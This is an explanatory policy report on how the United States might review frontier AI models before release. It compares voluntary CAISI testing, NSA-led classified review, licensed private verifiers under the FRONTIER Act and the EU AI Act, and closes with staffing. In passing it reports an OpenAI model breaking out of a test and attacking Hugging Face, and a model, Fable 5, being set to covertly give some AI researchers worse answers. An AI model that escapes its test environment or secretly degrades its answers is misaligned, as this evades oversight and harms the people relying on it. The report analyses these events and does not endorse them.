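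Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe two dangers for a government that fails to prepare. It may overreact, because officials who learn about a threat late and have no measured response ready will resort to a ban or turn to the intelligence agencies, which favour secrecy and central control. Or it may be unable to act, because officials start to worry about an open-weight model only after its release, or about advanced chips only after a company has shipped them abroad. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that unpredictable crackdowns discourage honesty. A developer that finds dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to tell officials if the last company to report a danger faced a ban.

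The events of 2026 fit the warning about overreaction. In May, Hassett briefly suggested FDA-style approval. In June, the administration shut off Anthropic's models over a vulnerability that the company said was common in openly available ones. Competent testers could check that claim, and CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations by then. But having testers isn't enough if the officials who make the decision do not consult or believe them. Testing is also only a partial answer to helplessness, because once an open-weight model is in circulation, testing can at most warn defenders sooner.

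Some opponents fear that a capable regulator will look for things to regulate. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures give officials information rather than power over companies, and that they left out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. This is a good answer to worries about building the government's skill at testing models. It is less reassuring about a permanent agency with a wide mandate, because Congress could easily make the agency's reviews compulsory later, and OpenAI's plan already includes that step.

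### Access that companies can withdraw

The weakness of voluntary review is that a developer who expects a bad result can refuse it. Ball and Frazier looked for a law that would let the president require review and did not find a convincing one. The most likely candidate was the Defense Production Act of 1950. Biden used it to require AI testing, but Trump revoked his order. The act lets the government put defence contracts first and collect information about industrial supply, but neither power clearly covers forcing a company to hand over a model.

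Ball and Frazier reply that developers have good reasons to agree to a short voluntary review. No company wants news reports that it skipped a government test shortly before a wave of cyberattacks. They imagine a lab releasing a model that is good at hacking days before an election, then facing claims that attackers used it to tamper with the result. A review would make such claims less believable, and might persuade politicians that they don't need a compulsory one. In return, CISA would have to protect what developers share with it, because a leak could end the developers' cooperation.

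So far the record supports them. CAISI's agreements survived a change of president and a renegotiation, and the number of companies grew from two to five. But companies risked little by cooperating, because the agreements gave CAISI no power to delay a release. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 in late June was a better test of voluntary cooperation. The company agreed to it two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's models began, so it had seen what could happen to a company that fell out with the administration. Voluntary review may depend on companies believing that the government could otherwise impose something worse.

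Most supporters see voluntary review as a first stage. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect Congress to set reporting rules and safety standards eventually, but they thought a major AI law was unlikely in 2026 and did not want to wait for one. A reporting requirement would be an easy early step. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, and they say the companies did not object to the basic idea. Officials would learn from these reports that a model was coming, but testers would still need a way to get access to it.

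### A standards body asked to regulate

NIST writes standards and measures things but does not regulate anyone. Ball considers this a serious problem for his own proposal, because deciding which models must have a staged release is plainly regulation, he writes, and goes against NIST's "cultural DNA". He also expects internal politics to hinder CAISI, doubts that any single agency could handle the work, and thinks relying on CAISI alone would be untenable.

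The best reply is to separate testing from deciding. OpenAI proposes that CAISI evaluate models and recommend changes, and that its director report directly to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. Trump's order also partly separates the two jobs by leaving the decision to the NSA. NIST is good at measurement, and a company may speak more freely to testers who cannot punish it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call CAISI the administration's best bet for a cooperative relationship with the labs.

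NIST's tradition also helps with developing good practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants CAISI to bring companies and outside experts together to agree on what that is, and says CAISI has already had some success on a low budget. Agreed practices would help a court decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care. CAISI could also measure models against them, as well as against rival models' scores.

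The separation works well while developers accept CAISI's advice. If a developer refuses, somebody else has to decide within days whether to overrule it, using results they did not produce and may not fully understand. OpenAI proposes requiring the developer to publish the findings and explain how it responded. That would put the developer's reputation at risk, but if it published only at launch, defenders would learn of the danger on the same day that attackers got the model.

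## The case for putting security agencies in charge

A security agency could avoid that problem by warning defenders in secret. *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), a Defense One article, cites a Washington Post report that in May 2026 the White House proposed an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community and Commerce Department officials resisted. During the dispute, which the Post's sources called a "knife fight", CAISI took down the web page announcing its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Lawfare. In June, Executive Order 14409 settled part of the dispute by letting the NSA's director decide which models count as covered frontier models.

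### What the agencies already have

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have early access to the most capable hacking tools, though he wanted the Commerce Department involved too. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an event, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

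The simplest argument for the NSA is its skill. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls it the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to red-team top models, which means attacking them to test them. "Only" is too strong, since CAISI also tests such models, but CAISI has far fewer resources. Dean Ball put its budget at less than $10 million, while tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's Maryland headquarters.

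*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, an earlier Hoover Institution paper by Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), makes a deeper argument. It distinguishes checking a company's product from working out what an enemy could build. The second job may require training models to do harm, much as vaccine researchers have to handle the pathogen they want to stop. It may also need intelligence about what hostile governments are attempting. Companies have neither the secret information nor a commercial reason to do this work. For example, a tester checking whether a model would help a foreign military break into a US network would want to know which flaws that military already uses and have a copy of the network to practise on, but no government will give either to a private laboratory without strict controls.

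But Zelikow and his co-authors do not conclude that intelligence agencies should take over. They are reluctant to second-guess the American and British decision to keep civilian institutes in the lead, with links to the agencies that hold the secrets. One reason is that the work depends on allies and on staff from many countries, and national security rules tend to make it harder to work with both. They also think the people who evaluate threats should not regulate the industry.

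The agencies are also less well equipped than their reputation suggests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in May they were short of advanced AI chips, and that the White House chief of staff let the NSA keep using an Anthropic model to get around the shortage, although the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain threat. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that the order does not explain how the agencies will find the staff and resources to test models. Testing a model's hacking ability depends largely on skill at breaking into computers, but it also requires knowing how to get the best performance out of the model.

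In August, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave another reason for avoiding a public rulebook. He said that a regulatory regime would be obsolete 48 hours after it was finished and that he wanted a flexible structure for sharing information, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). His argument supports giving officials discretion, but it applies equally well to civilian officials.

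### What a classified benchmark permits and prevents

A secret test has three advantages. Publishing detailed hacking benchmarks could show attackers how to improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. Developers can't train a model on problems they have never seen, so a good score is more likely to reflect real ability. Testers can also include flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

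These reasons apply to the test problems and detailed results. They are weaker for the threshold, although a developer who knew it could tune a model to fall just below it. They do not apply to procedure, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review takes or how a company can appeal. Yet the administration has not shared even the unclassified framework.

Secrecy also limits who can find a mistake. Suppose the threshold is 55% and a model solves 12 of 20 secret tasks, or 60%. Three of the tasks it solved were set up wrongly and could be passed without any hacking skill. Without them the score is 9 out of 17, or 53%, which is below the threshold. The developer's engineers might find the fault in an afternoon if they could see the tasks. An error that puts a dangerous model below the threshold is worse, because its developer has no reason to complain and nobody else outside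 government knows enough to do so.

Under the order, officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". They share the threshold on the same terms, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A developer might therefore learn that its model is covered without learning which ability caused the problem or how to fix it. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that a company can refuse to hand over its model but cannot contest the designation. The designation creates no legal duty, but few companies would ignore it after what happened to Anthropic in June.

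The secrecy also spread to civilian testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. In a letter released with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again where possible. He praised the NSA's expertise but noted that CAISI's published work had warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

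### An agency that also attacks

Ball warns that a government regulator would hoard models. This concern applies most strongly to security agencies, because they are the ones that keep software flaws secret in order to spy. Ball does not object to the spying and wants the United States to be good at it. But spying makes governments the only wholly legitimate actors with a reason to want some software to stay insecure.

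Suppose such a government controls access to Mythos Preview. If Microsoft gets the model, it may repair a flaw that the NSA has used for years, which would make Microsoft's customers safer but close off one of the NSA's ways into its targets. An official could keep the flaw open for another month by delaying Microsoft's access that long, and outsiders could not distinguish this motive from ordinary caution. Ball would happily accept the loss to American spying in return for safer software. He doubts that an agency with the power to restrict models would make the same choice, and he expects the temptation to grow.

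The NSA has a conflict of interest because it decides which models need special handling and is also keen to use them. *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reports that the agency tested Mythos on Microsoft software. According to Defense One, officials told the New York Times that the NSA was also using the model to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A presidential directive in June 2026 required security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The review window could give the NSA a head start of up to 30 days in finding flaws that trusted partners would later repair, though there is no public evidence that it has used the window this way.

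A recent warning from the NSA, however, is some evidence that the agency also cares about defense, since an agency interested only in attack would have kept quiet. Code-breaking is one of the NSA's main jobs, but in early December it publicly urged a faster move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that this hastened the warning.

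According to the same report, the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because it feared that China would steal it. The NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*) but did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). A pause would keep a dangerous method away from thieves, and it would also protect any lead the NSA had in code-breaking. Ball argues that an agency with both interests cannot easily prove which one it acted on.

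### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States already has a way of handling this conflict for individual flaws. It is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, "equities" being government jargon for the interests at stake, and the White House published its charter in 2017. *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* and EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017) between them describe these steps:

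1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA acts as secretariat.
2. Other agencies with a stake have five business days to agree or object.
3. A review board ratifies the consensus or votes. Its members include Homeland Security, Commerce, the CIA, the FBI and the NSA.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the company within seven business days when possible.

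The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* states that its main aim is to protect the public's cybersecurity by disclosing software vulnerabilities. Ball notes that no other country with major hacking capabilities, such as China or Russia, is known to have a similar process.

The process has a gap because it exempts flaws covered by agreements that limit what the government may disclose. Non-disclosure agreements are very common in this trade, according to a critic quoted in Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*. The order requires non-disclosure protections for AI models under review, so a badly worded agreement might also cover flaws that an agency found using the model. The charter is also a policy rather than a law, and a president could change it "with the stroke of a pen",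 as another critic put it in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017).

Even a perfect version would answer only part of Ball's objection, because the board considers only flaws that the government already knows about. Keeping a model from software companies leaves thousands of flaws undiscovered, and no agency has to submit those. The board would also struggle to consider flaws one by one if a model found hundreds in a week.

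The NSA is only one member of the board in this process, and that arrangement is worth copying. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, the NSA's director decides after consulting other agencies. A similar board for models could require the NSA to win a vote that included Commerce and CISA before the government asked a developer to hold back a tool that defenders wanted.

### How secrecy attracts more power

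In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht worries about what happens once the important information is secret, a concern that would apply even to an agency with no interest in attack. He calls the NSA "a vital node of power in American AI policy" because it defines which models concern the security agencies and may see them first. Once officials have weeks to study a model, they will realise that they could intervene. They could delay a release without blocking it, by taking longer over the tests or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday.

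Outsiders cannot challenge a delay if they lack the clearance to see the reason for it. The agencies can then argue that only they have the knowledge and secure facilities for the next task, and their answer to doubters is also secret. Leicht expects each new incident to add some control, because officials will overreach and critics will force them to give up only part of the new power.

Leicht thinks this would hurt safety as well as liberty. After an OpenAI model broke out of a test in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, got the job of examining what went wrong. He would feel much worse if an overconfident intelligence agency with too few resources had done it alone.

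Some later events fit his prediction. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). VandeHei wrote in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and that this was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He didn't name the models, so the claim is hard to assess. If it is true, the order's assurance that it creates no licensing requirement has little practical effect.

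Other events fit less well. Leicht expected officials to tighten control of open-weight models, but Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework leaves them out. CAISI also survived, still leads the unclassified tests, and, like the NSA, was told about the encryption research. Leicht sees CAISI's recovery as a sign that a good enough civilian agency gets invited back.

He also concedes that the case for security control is too strong to defeat outright. He would rather spread the power by keeping civilian agencies involved, passing a basic law soon and building outside evaluators until they are better at testing than the NSA. He also likes the idea of an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but cannot regulate airlines.

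### Dividing the work

Publishing everything would be an unsafe way to meet Leicht's concern. A public report on how close a model had come to breaking a widely used code would show attackers where to direct their computing power. Some of the models that Zelikow and his co-authors want built should never leave a secure laboratory. In practice, governments have to choose which tests to keep secret and who outside the agency running them gets to check them.

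One possible division combines the proposals of Zelikow and his co-authors, Budd, and Mingyan Liu of the Federation of American Scientists:

| Work | Who leads | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Test general hacking skill and safeguards | CAISI | Methods and scores, once publication is safe |
| Test models using secret intelligence or copies of military networks | NSA | The verdict and a general reason for it |
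| Build deliberately dangerous models and study defences | Energy Department laboratories, with developers | Advice on defences |
| Check the secret tests for errors | Federally funded research centres with cleared staff | Whether the tests are sound |

The developer would also need a role. A few of its employees could get clearances, see the tasks used to judge their model dangerous, and challenge faulty ones before the designation took effect. This would reveal some of the tasks to the company, so the testers would have to replace them.

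Britain is a partial precedent, since its civilian institute works with the security services. In 2024, Zelikow and colleagues thought Britain might be ahead of the United States in learning to run sensitive tests this way.

The hardest cases will be those where the agencies disagree. CAISI might find that a model is no better at hacking than one already on sale, while the NSA insists that its secret tests show it is better. CAISI could dispute this only if some of its staff had security clearances and could rerun the tests on classified computers, which OpenAI has proposed giving it.

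## The case for review required by law, by a regulator or by licensed private bodies

Neither CAISI nor the NSA can make a developer hand over a model, and no statute sets out when officials must allow a model's release. People who want review written into law see both as problems. A statute could require companies to accept checks, and require officials to give reasons, keep to deadlines and defend their decisions in court. Some supporters of a law want a public regulator to do the checking, and others want private bodies that the government licenses and oversees, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

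### A regulator with a veto

The White House disowned Kevin Hassett's comparison with drug approval within hours, but the idea predated his remark and had support in the AI industry. In July 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before public release, with outsiders and government security experts running some of the tests.

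Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued for compulsory review after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *After Mythos*, ARI praises Anthropic for holding the model back but doubts that anything would make the next developer do the same. A company's own safety rules may not be enough. GPT-5.3-Codex reached the "high" risk level for hacking under OpenAI's framework, and critics say the company released it without some of the safeguards that level required.

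ARI wants developers to submit a safety case, a document that aviation and energy companies already use. The document sets out a claim about safety, the evidence for it, and the assumptions and doubts that remain. A developer might claim that its model can't help a novice break into a hospital network, offer test results as evidence, and assume that nobody has stolen the model's files. A reviewer could then challenge the assumption even if the tests were sound. ARI concedes that safety cases don't address abilities that spread without the developer's consent, for example when a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

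*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as the power to require a company to test its product, combined with the power to decide from the results whether the company may go ahead. OpenAI's plan for compulsory CAISI evaluations includes only the power to require testing, so it would not count as approval regulation.

Linking the powers changes how companies behave. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would gather for itself, so the company tests more, and that testing accounts for most of the system's cost. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so they have good reason to stay honest with the agency that will review their next product. Frontier developers would have the same reason, because they replace their models every few months.

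For a new drug in the United States, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The company tests a molecule on animals, registers it with the FDA, and then tests it on people in phases. The FDA sees the results on about the same schedule as the company.
2. The company submits a dossier. It bears the burden of proof, so a drug with ambiguous results stays off the market.
3. The FDA approves the drug or refuses it. A refusal has to rest on grounds listed in the statute, and the agency has to explain it in writing.
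4. The company can appeal within the agency and then go to court.
5. After approval, the FDA can demand more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

Critics of an FDA for AI focus on its power to veto releases and tend to leave out the limits on that power. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Dean Ball, who also opposes an FDA for AI, compares those limits with what happened to Anthropic in June. A drug company rejected by the FDA would know why, but in Anthropic's case Ball could find no published text or policy to analyse and could not establish which officials had asked for what.

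### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The drug that a patient takes is the same molecule that the company tested, but an AI model changes after launch. Its developer trains new versions, gives it new tools and adjusts its safeguards, and customers may train it further themselves. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes need a new approval. Requiring approval for all of them would make developers wait for permission to fix a bug, while requiring it for very few could let an approved model become dangerous without another review.

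Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate how often a new drug will cause it. If 3,000 randomly chosen patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, a statistician can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 patients will have it. The same calculation is misleading for jailbreaks, because attackers look for the one prompt that works and then share it. A failure that was absent from 3,000 ordinary conversations could turn up in thousands the following week. Carpenter and Ezell call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody can put a reliable probability on the harm.

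They list two other ways in which drug regulation fits AI poorly. AI can harm people who never used it, and responsibility is divided among the developer, the companies that build on its model and the people who use the result. Another difference is that a drug company earns little from a molecule it cannot sell, whereas a veto over release would not stop an AI developer from using an unreleased model for its own coding and research.

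Some conditions do hold, since only a few companies build frontier models and they are well known. Carpenter and Ezell reject simply copying the FDA, but they think that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could remove some of the obstacles. They also note that approval usually operates alongside lawsuits and industry standards, so a government need not choose one.

### Private checkers with a public licence

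Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI with Jack Clark in 2019. In her scheme, elected governments decide how much catastrophic risk the public will accept and what counts as unfair. Licensed private bodies then compete to work out how developers can meet those goals. Ball based his proposal on hers.

Ball illustrates the split with two disputes from June. One was over Anthropic's arranging for Fable 5 to secretly give worse answers to some people doing AI research, a decision it soon reversed. Ball thinks nobody needed an audit to see that this was unfair, and that politics handles such questions tolerably well. The other was over how dangerous a particular jailbreak was, which takes technical knowledge and time to judge. White House officials had little of either, and they already disliked the company.

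The most detailed version in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward in July. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Size, over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
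| Large frontier | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor to check that the company follows it |
| Very large frontier | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with the technology. It would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes this approach because Congress would not have to write technical standards into law.

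An IVO would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether those fixes were enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

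The IVO assesses a company's safety system but does not approve models before release, so the company can launch a model between reports. The bill sets no direct fine for rejecting an IVO's advice, although it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when a developer must act.

Under the IVO's standard, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The bill doesn't specify how much benefit would justify how much risk. Unless the Under Secretary does, each IVO will have to make a political judgment that Hadfield would leave to elected governments.

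Developers would choose and pay their IVOs, which would tempt them to pick a lenient one. The bill forbids paying the yearly auditors an amount that depends on the audit's result, but it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, wants them to compete, and Capitol Releases quotes its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, as saying they would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". But the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

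That leaves the threat of losing the licence, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke if an IVO lost its independence, used obsolete methods or passed models with inadequate safeguards. But catastrophes are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence that an IVO is strict. Suppose a lax IVO's clients together have a 1% chance of causing one each year, and a strict IVO's clients 0.1%. After ten years, the lax IVO would have about a 90% chance of a clean record, against 99% for the strict one. The government would therefore need its own experts to judge the IVOs' work directly.

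### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, and Boeing employees did much of it for the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. On each flight, a wrong reading from a single sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

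A team of American and foreign regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly. Boeing had made the program more powerful during development, but its certification documents did not fully describe the change. The team also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who checked designs for the FAA.

The House transportation committee's harsher 2020 report blamed Boeing for rushing to compete with Airbus, making poor design assumptions and concealing information, and the FAA for weak oversight. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, while Boeing assumed that pilots would need four. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests knew this and did not tell the agency.

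An advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation, and Congress kept it. But a law passed in December 2020 required the FAA to approve the employees chosen to do the delegated checking and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, because the FAA could not have done all the checking alone but had delegated so much that it no longer knew what to ask about.

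IVOs would be more independent than Boeing's employees, since they would be separate organisations and report directly to the government. But they would still depend on the developer for their fees. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that suggests how much this matters. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most, but Congress could copy all of them. It could collect fees from developers and have the Under Secretary assign the IVOs.

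### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act does give the government one strong power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, whereas the FDA places the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold one and decide. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, but could be renewed on fresh evidence. The developer could then challenge it in federal court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful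 violators could go to prison.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would have given Anthropic less protection than it seems to offer against the export controls on the company's models, which lasted 18 days. A provisional order could have lasted just as long without a decision from the hearing, and before a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Officials could also avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for the restriction.

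### Rival bills and the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). One dispute was over the draft's plan to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

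The July bill has no such time limit. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. It is unclear whether "new" duties would include those already in force.

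LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that this Congress does not pass before the next one begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a rival to the FRONTIER Act, called the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), states could adopt stronger rules. This is the clearest difference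 from the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

Other proposals rely more on public agencies. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department programme before deploying them. A Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models and advanced chips. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, campaigned for an independent AI agency.

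Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Trahan plans to push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. Supporters could instead attach a measure to a bill that Congress has to pass each year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at Raymond James, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. He may be right, but legislators writing a law during a crisis would have little time to get the rules on appeals and conflicts of interest right.

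### The European Union's powers

The European Union's AI Act is already binding. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

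The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge them in the EU's Court of Justice.

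For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty of $1 million a day, a single violation would have to continue for about four years to cost as much.

| System | Who checks | Permission needed before release? | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | FDA, using the company's trials | Yes | Refuse or withdraw approval |
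| FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVOs | No | Suspend development, release or internal use in an emergency |
| EU AI Act | The developer, with checks by the AI Office | No | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The AI Office therefore has more power to investigate than CAISI, but it has no general power to block a model before launch. A withdrawal order also could not recall open-weight files that people had already downloaded.

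## Whether governments can hire and keep the experts

The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but it needs staff who know what to do with that access. CAISI and the NSA need the same kind of people, and so would an official deciding which private verifiers to license. AI companies also want these people, and can usually pay them more and hire them faster.

### The skills a review needs

A review of a frontier model calls on at least six kinds of expert:

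- Model evaluators write the tasks, get the best performance out of the model, and work out whether a failure reflects a lack of ability or a badly written prompt.
- Security researchers build the simulated networks and judge whether an attack is new or merely a rerun of a known one.
- Biologists and chemists decide whether an answer would really help somebody make a weapon.
- Secure computing engineers stop the model, its files and the test problems from getting out.
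- Lawyers negotiate access with developers and write terms that protect trade secrets.
- Programme managers get all of this done before the launch date.

Few people have more than two of these skills, which makes errors likely. A biologist with little practice in using AI models may word a question badly, get a vague answer and underestimate what the model can do. An AI engineer may mistake a textbook protocol for a dangerous discovery.

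Even the managers need some technical knowledge. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was advertising two such posts, *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* and *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*.

### What the money buys

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026. If each technical employee costs $300,000 a year, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 33 people, or 20 if it kept back 40% for computing power, contractors and secure rooms. The $300,000 is an assumption meant to cover a salary of about $190,000, benefits worth a third of that salary, and a share of the office, equipment and support staff.

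Twenty people might make up one full review team. Five developers have agreements with CAISI. If each developer launched three important models a year and each review took three weeks, the team would be busy for 45 weeks of the year. It would have almost no time to build new tests, and nobody to spare if two companies launched in the same week. Many of the 40-odd evaluations that CAISI had completed by May were presumably much smaller than these reviews. The $20 million a year in the House science committee's bill would pay for a second team.

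Britain spends far more. Its science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned £66 million for UK AISI in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years. The lower figure is roughly $80 million, which matches the Associated Press's ratio. DSIT says the money is enough to maintain current operations, but inflation would make that difficult. At 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy only what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27, and the models will probably need much harder tests by then.

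The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Most of its offers for technical jobs are between £65,000 and £145,000, including a "technical talent allowance". It also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension. Even if 100 people each earned £145,000, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the budget. The institute could afford to pay its best testers much more, so civil service pay rules probably limit salaries more than the budget does.

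UK AISI also has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion in total, though it shares the machines with other researchers. This access lets it run large experiments without asking a developer for computing time. In the United States, even the NSA was short of advanced chips in May.

The EU's AI Office is harder to compare because only some of its staff work on frontier models. The European Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but that included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also promotes the use of AI. It hires many of its specialists on fixed-term contracts at standard EU pay rates. The office has the strongest legal powers of the three, but it planned from the start to buy some of its expertise from outside. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million to contractors for help in assessing risks such as biological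 weapons, hacking and loss of human control.

### How the United States hires specialists

An ordinary federal hire takes about 100 days on average, and a top-secret clearance can add most of a year. Agencies have several ways to speed up the hiring itself or get around the pay scale.

| Route | Whom it suits | Pay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
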